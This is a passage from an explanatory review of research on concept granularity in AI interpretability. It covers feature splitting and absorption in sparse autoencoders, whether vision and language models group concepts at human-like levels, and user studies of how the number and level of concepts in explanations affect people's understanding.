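An SAE with room for only one feature learns the general concept, "punctuation". If it has room for two, it learns the specific concepts instead, which is called feature splitting. Room for a third feature doesn't restore "punctuation", because using it would make two features active for each mark instead of one. The model's activity still contains the general concept (the first number is 2 in both cases), but no single feature represents it.

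Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann's team give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, Lily and Sue had their own features, and the general feature was no longer active on either name. The "Lily" feature already encoded that Lily is female, so activating the general feature as well would only have raised the loss.

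This could easily mislead an overseer. Someone checking whether a recruitment model takes account of gender might look for activity in a feature labelled "female names". The feature would be active for Mary and Jane but not for Lily, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored Lily's gender.

Absorption also changes which features count as general. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of examples it applies to. After absorption, the sets for "female names" and "Lily" no longer overlap, so the two features appear to be on the same level, although the language model hasn't changed.

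### Different sizes, different features

Developers choose how many features an SAE will have before training it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests what the extra features in a larger SAE add. The researchers trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2, an early language model, and then moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that made the smaller SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activity more accurate had supplied missing information, while one that made it less accurate duplicated information the SAE already had.

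When a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the features in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Many of the others were finer or recombined versions of existing features. A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, so a designer who wants general concepts can't just train a small SAE.

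A large dictionary also does not necessarily reach the smallest units. Leask's team trained a second SAE on the features of a large one to see whether those features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, so the parts were usually informative.

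These breakdowns mix broader categories with other related concepts. "Scientist" is a category that Einstein belongs to, while "Germany" is a country associated with him. A large dictionary may therefore combine several general concepts into one feature, just as it might have one feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". Moving from "Einstein" to a broader concept would then mean choosing among several.

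Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, so their results don't rule out that a better method could find a single natural set of concepts.

### Different starting points, different features

Two training runs can produce different features even when the SAE's size is fixed. An SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and matched up the features from each pair of runs. They counted two features as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language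 model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs on a smaller model shared 42%. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the features that the runs did not share had good labels. For example, one run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in another run responded to fragments of longer words. An overseer who saw only the second run would have no reason to suspect that the country-name concept could be found.

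The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

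The unstable features were usually less important. Their labels often described surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable features harmed the language model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the model's activity in each run, so the runs seem to have divided the same material differently.

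The stable features help make explanations reproducible, but they don't settle which level of concept to use, because they ranged from single words to broad concepts that many different words can express. Groups of related features may be more reliable than individual features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models. If so, a label for a whole group would depend less on chance differences between runs than a label for a single feature.

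The amount of text that an SAE processes at once also affects the level of the concepts it finds. Most SAEs for language models process one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead averaged the model's activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training an SAE on it. They sampled 1,000 features each from this SAE and a single-token SAE, and counted a feature as high-level if most of its strongest examples shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. The share of high-level features was 17.2% with single tokens and 34.8% with passages. Both SAEs had the same number of features and were trained on activity from the same model, so the difference came from the developers' choice of input.

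### Training several levels at once

Since a single dictionary tends to lose its general features, Bussmann's team trained several dictionaries nested like Russian dolls. Their Matryoshka SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 the next, then the first 14,336, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the model's activity on its own, and the loss is the sum of all five reconstruction errors.

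In the punctuation example, suppose the first feature must copy each mark alone before two others can help. A "comma" feature would copy question marks badly, so the best first feature is "punctuation", or (2, 0.5, 0.5). The later features then correct the copy by adding (0, 0.5, −0.5) for a comma and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for a question mark. "Punctuation" stays active for both marks because removing it would spoil the first copy.

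To measure absorption, the researchers looked for features that detect a word's first letter and counted how often more specific features activated in their place. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard one. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the model's activity slightly less accurately, capturing 70% of the variation instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

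These results show that a single SAE can contain both general and specific features. But the developers chose the five sizes, so the levels may not come from the model itself. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across runs or when the permitted number of active features changes.

### What a proper hierarchy would have to do

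The first-letter test detects gaps in a general feature, but a hierarchy of concepts has to do more than avoid gaps. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out seven requirements for a hierarchy. In their example, "tennis" is a general concept, or parent, and "tennis racket" is one of its more specific concepts, or children.

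Each feature should stand for something a person can understand. A child feature should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble each other. The remaining requirements concern individual images. Whenever "tennis racket" is active, its parent "tennis" should be active too, and usually at least as strongly. When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children should usually be active. The more active the children are, the more active the parent should be.

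Grandien's team compared six kinds of SAE on activity from three image-processing models. Five of the six don't produce an explicit hierarchy, so the researchers built one by checking how often one feature was active when another was. These are the averages for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions:

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|
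| Standard | 2,120 | 80 |
| Grouped features (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had little below their second level. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary size, so it has to reconstruct the activity with a few active features and then again with more. Its hierarchies were five or six levels deep, but the features became clearly more specific only between the first and second levels and were about equally specific below that. A designer who moved from the third level to the fourth might therefore not get a more specific explanation.

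Building the hierarchy in advance did not help. H-SAE has two levels, and its child features were consistently active together with their parents, but the children were often more general than the parents or had no clear meaning. A neat diagram of such features would make them look more ordered to an overseer than they are.

Grandien and colleagues also identified a "soft" form of absorption, in which the general feature gets weaker as a specific one gets stronger, rather than switching off as it does in the usual form. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced the usual form but still showed the soft one. This could distort any explanation that shows only the strongest few concepts. For example, "tennis" would be more likely to drop off the list when the racket in the photograph is clearer.

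### Angels among the birds

The hierarchies contain some odd groups. In the deepest hierarchy, a group for "pool" included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP learned from captions, so it probably linked these through the word "pool" despite their different appearances. An overseer who saw only the label "pool" would expect the feature to respond to water.

A group for birds in the same hierarchy included angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. The chicken group divided further into roosters, hens and eggs. A rooster is a kind of chicken, but an egg isn't, so moving up a level sometimes gives a broader kind and sometimes only something related. The definition that Grandien and colleagues use allows this, since it lets a tennis racket fall under tennis without being a kind of tennis. An overseer can therefore infer that something is a bird because it is a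 chicken, but not because it is an egg.

The researchers' scores can't reliably detect such problems because they don't use human judgement. For example, a feature gets a higher specificity score if the images that activate it are more alike according to an image-processing model. Grandien's team checked some of the scores against an existing hierarchy of image labels, but acknowledge that the scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy makes sense to people.

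Joint activity is also weak evidence that two features are parent and child. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. By the usual test, the political feature would be a child of the time feature. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, which made it an apparent parent of almost every other feature.

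In a Tree SAE, a child can be active only when its parent is, and each level learns to add detail to the copy made by the levels above. Cao and colleagues used a stricter test. They trained a separate detector for each child's concept and checked whether the directions of both parent and child were among the five most similar to the detector's. Substantially more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other SAEs, and Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting. But many of the Tree SAEs' features were never active, and some pairs failed. The experiments covered only the smallest version of GPT-2.

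### Splitting a concept that people already use

A designer can avoid some of these problems by fixing the upper level in advance. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start with a variant of the concept bottleneck model that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. It is trained on images labelled with general concepts, such as "contains vegetables". They then train one SAE on the lists from images where the model detects vegetables and another on the lists from the remaining images. The first SAE might find "contains onions" and "contains carrots", although nobody labelled either. A new model then learns both levels, and an expert can correct it at either level.

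Adding the extra level reduced accuracy only slightly. In a study, 20 people judged whether each new concept was an example of its parent. They said the two were related in 67.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen words. However, the 67.9% includes the 7.3% of answers in which participants considered the two concepts the same, so only 60.6% identified a more specific concept. Participants also thought the images matched the new concept's name in just 54.8% of cases.

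This method gives a designer a general concept that people chose and specific ones that an SAE found. People also helped determine the specific concepts, because for most of the datasets, Hill and colleagues kept a new concept only if it matched one on a list they had prepared. This let them measure accuracy, but it also excluded any concept they had not thought of, such as a ruler beside a mole.

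### Putting features back together

Researchers who start with fine features often recombine them by hand. In 2025, a team at Anthropic did this when tracing how a Claude model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The computation involved too many features to follow one by one, so the team merged those with related meanings and similar roles into groups, such as one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They could then describe the computation in a few steps: Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. They tested this account by changing the activity of whole groups. When they replaced the Texas group with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

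The people who did the grouping decided which differences to ignore, so in one sense they chose the level. Two researchers could draw the boundaries differently and both might pass a test like this one. But the choice was not arbitrary, because a level can be too general or too specific by the test of proportionality. "A US state" would be too general for this question, because changing the state changed the answer. A feature for Texas in one context would be too specific if another Texas feature could replace it without affecting the answer.

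So experiments can find a level once somebody has fixed the question. For a different question, such as why the model named a city at all, the same features might belong in a larger group. An overseer reading a diagram of such groups needs to know which question its makers had in mind, and ideally should be able to open a group to see its features.

### The case that atomic features exist

Some researchers think the failures described so far come from poorly chosen settings and that models do have a natural set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that each of a model's representations is the sum of a few features, which they call atoms, drawn from a very large fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common atoms and larger dictionaries add rarer ones.

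They give the example of a person who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" would be handy at first. But to describe a tree in a field, the person would have to add a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks often appear apart, separate words are more efficient.

This argument doesn't apply directly to the punctuation example, where a comma never appears without punctuation. For hierarchies, the researchers prove a separate result, which assumes, among other things, that the strengths of the general and specific features vary independently. If the activity were (3, 1, 0) at some commas and (2, 2, 0) at others, no single "comma" feature could copy both exactly at any strength, but separate "punctuation" and "comma" features could. The general feature would then be worth keeping if the SAE is allowed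 enough active features at once.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They first predicted that many features of a small SAE would reappear in all larger ones. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. They also predicted that SAEs trained on different collections of text would share features, and between 26% and 59% matched. With principal component analysis, an older method, at most 15% matched, and in most cases none did.

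The most surprising prediction was that a general feature lost to splitting should come back in a large enough dictionary. This happened with a feature for words beginning with "a". Medium-sized SAEs replaced it with features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", but the largest ones recovered it. The loss at medium sizes disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest had. This suggests splitting may be due more to a strict limit on active features than to the size of the dictionary.

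These results are hard to reconcile with the view that SAE features are arbitrary. They conflict less with the seed experiments than they seem to. Peng and colleagues tested whether the features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, and small dictionaries contain mostly common concepts. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries, which contain many rare features, with each other. Common features could be stable and rare ones unstable, as Gerasimov and colleagues also found. It is less certain that the same holds for models that write text or act as agents, because the theory's tests used only embedding models.

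Even if the theory is right, it would determine the list of concepts but not the level of an explanation. The largest SAE in the study contained 114,762 pairs of general and specific features. One chain ran from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns", and another from "music" to "jazz" to "John Coltrane". If all of these are atoms, then a text about hash browns activates all three food features. Each would be a true description of what the model represents, so a designer would still have to choose which one to show the overseer.

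## Whether models group things at the levels people use

A language model could choose between "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns", since it learned from human writing and may pick the word a person would. But that word may not match how the model being explained groups things internally. Suppose a language model explains the skin classifier's output and writes "atypical pigment network" where a dermatologist would. The classifier might still treat each of those lesions as more similar to other photographs taken in the same light than to one another. The dermatologist would find the explanation natural but still predict the classifier's output poorly.

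### The names models give to pictures

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B, two small models that accept images and respond in text. They showed each model 50 pictures from each of 565 everyday categories, such as anchor, antelope and balloon, and asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words". A program found the category's name in 17,030 of Llama's 28,250 descriptions (60%) and 14,766 of Molmo's (52%).

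The researchers treat any rate above 50% as a preference for the basic level because people use basic names most often. But the most common of three levels could have a share just above a third, so the 50% threshold is based on an argument rather than a measurement. Rosch's students used the basic name for more than 98% of their pictures. They were naming single objects rather than busy photographs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 52% is far below 98%.

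Matching words also causes errors in both directions. A specific name like "grizzly bear" can count as basic because it contains "bear", while "robin" wouldn't because it doesn't contain "bird". If a picture's category were "couch", the answer "sofa" would count as a miss, although both words are at the same level. The picture collection's makers chose the categories because their names are common and concrete, without running Rosch's tests, so "basic" here means little more than "common word for a visible thing".

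### Asking a model to act as an expert

Sawyer and colleagues then asked the models to name the kind of expert who would know about the picture, claim to be one, and describe the subject as that expert. The share of descriptions with the everyday name fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. The researchers see this as the same shift found in human experts. However, they assumed that all the other descriptions were more specific or more general, without checking which. Some may have used synonyms or been mistaken.

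Other answers may have been cut off, because each had a limit of 30 tokens and the expert request used up part of it. For a picture of an anchor, one answer began "Marinier. I am a Marinier" before it got to the anchor. The request could also have added false matches, because an answer that begins "I am a dog trainer" contains "dog" even if it goes on to say "poodle".

The paper's test statistics are wrong too. The researchers used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

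z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is the rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures. For Llama, the ordinary and expert requests differ by 0.058, and chance would typically produce a difference of 0.0042, so z is about 14. The paper gives 77. Recalculating all six tests from the published counts gives these results:

| Comparison | Model | Rates | z in the paper | z from the counts |
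|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vs expert request | Llama | 60.3% vs 54.4% | 77 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary vs expert request | Molmo | 52.3% vs 49.2% | 17 | 7.3 |
| Living vs non-living, ordinary request | Llama | 63.0% vs 58.8% | 38 | 7.0 |
| Living vs non-living, ordinary request | Molmo | 54.0% vs 51.3% | 30 | 4.4 |
| Living vs non-living, expert request | Llama | 60.0% vs 51.3% | 50 | 14.1 |
| Living vs non-living, expert request | Molmo | 48.9% vs 49.4% | 9 | −0.7 |

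Chance rarely produces a z above 2 or below −2, so five of the six differences are probably real, but the last could be due to chance. Even the corrected values overstate the certainty, because they are calculated as if 50 pictures of anchors were 50 independent pieces of evidence. The expert request changed the wording by only three to six percentage points, and nobody checked the direction of the change.

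An earlier experiment more closely resembled the studies of bird and dog experts. In 2024, Leong and Lake, in *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models’ conceptual hierarchies*, gave GPT-4V and LLaVA standing instructions to act as an expert in a particular field and had them name what pictures showed. GPT-4V used more specific names within that field, but LLaVA did not. GPT-4V also used more basic names for dogs when instructed to act as a bird expert than when given no such instructions.

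GPT-4V changed the level at which it named dogs when it was instructed to play a different role, a shift that takes a birdwatcher years of practice to make with birds. Its stored knowledge of dogs stayed the same, so the change in names reflects the role it was playing. A designer may therefore be able to get the level they want by asking for it, but the names a model uses are a poor guide to how it organises what it knows.

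In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked Italian speakers for examples of 187 everyday concepts, such as "grizzly" for "bear", and compared them with examples from text and vision models. They also tested the models on inferring categories and judging how typical an example is. The models' agreement with people was low overall and varied considerably by subject area. An overseer who reads "bear" in an explanation may therefore think of different bears from the ones the model would list.

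### Which picture is the odd one out

Researchers can study grouping without using any names. They show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out; the other two are the pair that seem most alike. For a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, they find the two most similar lists and count the remaining picture as the model's choice. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they respond more to features such as background colour and texture.

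That example comes from a larger project by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which Nature published in November 2025. They collected judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. In the first, two pictures belong to one category and the third to another. In the second, all three come from the same category. In the third, all three come from very different categories, such as lemons, a telephone booth and a gazelle. The scores show how often each model chose the same picture as most people did, where guessing would give 33%:

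| | Two from one category | All from one category | All from different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person compared with the others | 89.2% | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Seven vision models | 70.4–93.7% | 40.8–62.9% | 35.5–57.4% |
| The same models after retraining | 93.1–94.2% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

The third kind was hard for people as well. They took 3.3 seconds on a typical triplet, compared with 2.0 seconds for the first kind, and agreed with one another much less.

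One model, ViT-L, scored best on the first kind of triplet (93.7%) and worst on the third (35.5%, barely better than guessing). It was trained to sort pictures into labelled classes, which doesn't reward placing lizards closer to dogs than to plants. A smaller model of the same type placed lizards close to some plants and fruits. "Because it is a lizard" could be a fair explanation of such a model's output, but "because it is an animal" would refer to a group the model hardly has.

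To retrain the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one strong model, the teacher, to match an existing collection of human odd-one-out choices. They then had the teacher judge a huge number of new triplets and trained the other models to reproduce its judgements. Afterwards, pictures from the same basic category were closer together, pictures that shared only a superordinate category were somewhat closer, and pictures from different superordinate categories were further apart. The models also got better at learning a new class from a single picture in 32 of 40 tests.

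On the third kind of triplet, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because people's choices vary, and a model trained on many people's choices can come close to the average.

Retraining helped much less with triplets from a single category than with the broadest ones. No retrained model scored above 62.9% on single-category triplets, and DINOv1 had already reached that score before retraining. A dermatologist comparing three pigmented lesions faces this kind of triplet. Retraining also produces a different model, so it makes a future system easier to explain but does not explain the one already in use.

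In the same experiments, everyday labels alone did not produce human-like groups, which bears on the proposal by Lukyanenko's team to build basic concepts into a model by labelling its training pictures with them. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared four older networks trained on the 565 everyday categories that Sawyer's team used with the same networks trained on 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a standard picture collection. They write that the everyday categories gave worse matches to people in most settings, but their figures are evenly split, with each collection ahead in 6 of 12 comparisons. On the broadest triplets, the everyday categories did better for three of the four networks, but no network scored above 47%.

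### How language models sort furniture and birds

A study of language models seems to have found the opposite pattern. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items, such as "chair" and "robin", from three classic psychology studies that sorted them into 34 categories, such as "furniture" and "bird". For each of more than 40 open models, a program grouped the items using the model's internal representations of the words. The researchers then scored how well these groups matched the human categories, with 0 being the agreement expected by chance and 1 a perfect match.

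All the models did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 at the first layer and about 0.55 at the layer in each model that matched people best. Size mattered little. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The models did worse on typicality, or how good an example of its category something is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was also closer than its representation of "penguin" to its representation of "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at typicality than the first layer.

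They argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do, and support this with a score that adds two costs. One is the number of bits of information that a grouping keeps about individual items:

bits = log₂(number of items) − average over items of log₂(size of the item's group)

The score adds two quantities, and lower is better. The first rises as groups get smaller. For example, eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, while eight items in four pairs give 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The second is how spread out the members of each group are, which falls as groups get smaller. The groups made from the models' representations scored lower than the human categories in every comparison. But the sorting program works by minimising spread, which is half of what the score measures, so the human categories had little chance of scoring lower. The typicality results are better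 evidence of a difference between models and people.

The vision models did worst on broad comparisons, while the language models did fairly well on broad categories and badly on finer structure. Much of this conflict arises because "broad" means different things in the two findings. Grouping a chair with a table rather than a robin is like the first kind of triplet, on which the vision models also did well. Neither kind of model was good at matters of degree, such as how birdlike a penguin is or whether a gazelle is more like lemons or a telephone booth.

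Training data probably explains some of the rest. Statements that lizards are animals are common in text but absent from photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from both, came within a percentage point of human agreement on the broadest triplets and within five points on the finest. It is the newest model in these experiments, and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may now be smaller.

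Both studies measured how well a model's groups match human groups at levels the researchers had picked. Neither tested whether one level stands out inside a model as "chair" does for people. To find such a basic level, researchers would have to compare levels within the same hierarchy, for example by calculating the category utility of "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair" from the model's features.

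### Concepts chosen by people, a language model and an algorithm

If a model's own groups don't match human ones, a designer can have a separate program choose concepts for the explanation and ask people whether they like the result. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, tested an algorithm that compares two sets of pictures. It looks up the pictures' object labels in a hierarchy of about 1.9 million Wikipedia categories and returns up to seven concepts that fit the first set but not the second. Three people wrote competing lists after looking at the pictures. Across 45 pairs of sets, 296 participants chose the human list over the algorithm's 87% of the time.

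In *Concept Induction using LLMs*, Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024) compared the human and algorithm lists with lists by GPT-4, which they had asked for general concepts from around the middle of the hierarchy. The 265 participants preferred the human lists to GPT-4's 69% of the time, and GPT-4's to the algorithm's 63% of the time. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it received only the object labels, while the human writers saw the pictures. Its list for a beauty salon included "Public Transport", perhaps because of stray labels such as "tram". Even so, its list beat the human one in 8 of the 45 comparisons. For a bakery, GPT-4 listed "Pastry Display" and "Cake Counter", while the human list included "Woman" and the algorithm's included "Ceiling" and "Floor".

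The two papers describe the algorithm's lists in opposite ways. Widmer and colleagues found its concepts more abstract than the human ones. Barua and colleagues criticise it for only naming objects in the pictures, and the bakery list fits that description. The algorithm may have lost because its concepts were too general, too specific or irrelevant, so the result doesn't show that people prefer middle-level concepts.

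A second experiment by Widmer and colleagues suggests that relevance mattered. They removed the algorithm's most abstract concepts to make its lists about as concrete as the human ones. A hundred people then each read a selection of the lists and decided which of two sets of pictures each list described. The sets differed in how a real classifier had labelled the pictures. For example, one set might contain pictures it had wrongly called kitchens, and the other pictures it had correctly judged not to be kitchens. People still did better with the human lists, scoring at least 3.1 on a scale where 0 means guessing, compared with between 1.7 and 2.1 with the algorithm's lists.

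The preferences also aren't evidence of how a model groups things internally. The lists described differences between sets of pictures, and in Widmer's first experiment, the classifier that supposedly sorted the pictures was imaginary, so a participant could prefer "Cake Counter" even if no model had ever used it.

People use more than one kind of concept when they write explanations themselves. *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 62 people saw pictures of everyday things such as zebras and sofas. They had to explain why each label was right, writing for someone who didn't know the category, such as a very young child. Some relied more on visual descriptions, such as black and white stripes, and others relied more on related kinds of thing, such as mentioning a chair to explain "sofa".

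Two computer vision experts rated the more visual explanations as better for teaching a beginner, though no beginners took part. When 124 people who saw neither the picture nor the label tried to guess the label, they were correct more often with the less visual explanations. A general practitioner who has never seen a pigment network may therefore need the thick brown lines described, while a dermatologist can recognise the same finding faster from how it fits with the signs they already know.

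### Human words without human groups

CapPa, one of the seven vision models in the odd-one-out study, had learned by writing captions for pictures. Before retraining, it matched people on 70% of the triplets with two pictures from one category, the lowest score of the seven, and on 43% of the broadest triplets. DINOv2, which had learned from pictures alone, scored 90% and 57%. In this fairly direct comparison, learning to describe pictures in words did not give CapPa the more human-like groups.

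But CapPa's output already contained most of the information needed to group things as people do, although other differences between pictures outweighed it. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried a milder adjustment, which reweighted and recombined the numbers in each model's output to fit human judgements without changing the model itself. On the broadest triplets, this raised CapPa from 43% to 67% and DINOv2 from 57% to 66%, but ViT-L only from 35% to 42%. CapPa's improvement fits *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), which reports that training on pictures and text together helps a model use its taxonomic knowledge but does not fundamentally change that knowledge.

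Human-sounding words are therefore weak evidence that a model groups things as people do. They make it more likely that the human distinction exists somewhere inside the model, but not that it shapes the model's decisions. Words can even lead a model to group things differently from people, as with the feature that grouped swimming pools with billiard tables.

A designer can test whether a skin classifier groups lesions as dermatologists do by having both pick the two most similar lesions from sets of three. Some sets should include two lesions that share an atypical pigment network and a third that resembles them only in lighting or skin tone. If the classifier keeps pairing lesions by lighting, "atypical pigment network" is probably the wrong name for what it responds to. If its pairs match the dermatologists', the designer still has to edit the network out of some pictures and see whether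 the diagnosis changes, because a model can represent a similarity without using it.

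## Whether the level people prefer helps them find faults

Even if the skin classifier groups lesions as dermatologists do, its explanations make it safer only if their readers notice when it goes wrong. Researchers have measured preference (how much people like an explanation or the system that gave it), prediction (how well they predict the system's output), and fault detection (how well they notice wrong outputs, or right outputs reached for bad reasons).

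A dermatologist might like the explanation "atypical pigment network" and use it to predict the classifier's next ten outputs correctly, without knowing that the classifier was relying on a ruler that appeared in every photograph with such a network.

### Coarse and fine concepts

The most direct test of granularity is in Mishra and Rzeszotarski's (2021) *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*. They crowdsourced concepts for a data set and tested explanations built from them on online participants. A balance between coarse and fine explanations helped participants estimate the model's predictions.

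This result fits the idea of proportionality. However, Mishra and Rzeszotarski define granularity by the data features an explanation uses, so "coarse" and "fine" need not differ the way "bird" and "song sparrow" do. The result is also little evidence of whether people can find faults, since a person can learn to predict a faulty model very well.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of narrower concepts that an algorithm had found inside an image classifier. People saw five picture fragments from one class, such as pieces of different photographs of the same kind of animal, and had to find the one that came from a different concept. People also had to tell a concept apart from one of its sub-concepts. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts made them slightly easier to understand. The gain was statistically significant for people with no knowledge of computer vision but not for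 experts in machine learning.

These experts knew about models, not about the things in the pictures, so the result doesn't contradict the expert shift. The task measured whether the fragments in a group look alike. Narrower groups should usually do well on it, even when they are narrow for a bad reason. For example, if every fragment in a group showed the same ruler, the odd one out would be very easy to find.

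### What each extra concept costs

The number of concepts in an explanation affects recognition more than prediction. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, when the list grew from 8 concepts to 32, people recognised fewer of the concepts present and the median time per image rose from 17.4 seconds to 46.2. The time per concept fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4, so people may have checked long lists less carefully.

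Yet the accuracy of their predictions hardly changed (64.8% with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32). The researchers calculated each prediction from the concepts a person had ticked. They added up those concepts' weights for each of four possible outputs and chose the output with the highest total. Missing a concept changed the prediction only if leaving out its weights gave a different output the highest total.

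People's preferences followed yet another pattern. When they chose among explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 33% chose 16, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64. They chose while looking at a chart of how many of the model's outputs each explanation accounted for, and some accepted a longer list because it was more accurate.

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues could not measure fault detection because it used only images for which the explanation, applied correctly, gave the same output as the model. This made the prediction task fair, but it removed the cases in which an overseer would most need to notice that an explanation had failed.

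Those concepts had familiar names, such as "bed" and "lamp". Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured the burden of learning concepts on the spot. They invented a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and explained it with a short list of rules. Some versions defined a name for a combination of symptoms at the top and used that name in the rules. For example, "condition A" might mean a cough with a fever. Other versions repeated "cough and fever" in full in the rules.

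Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or judge whether changing one symptom would alter the answer. They took about 6 seconds longer to answer correctly for each additional concept, and about 1 second longer for each additional line of rules. Repeating the same conditions in more rules made no reliable difference.

Lage and colleagues found that people were 13 seconds faster in the medical version, and 8 seconds faster in the recipe version, when the rules spelled out each concept instead of naming it. The researchers had expected names to save time, and they suggest that separate definitions made the explanation harder to scan.

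This is evidence against introducing new words casually, but it doesn't refute the argument by Hewitt and colleagues that short names are worth learning, because each named concept appeared only twice in the rules and every question was about a different alien. A dermatologist who used a new term every day would have far more chances to make up the time spent learning it.

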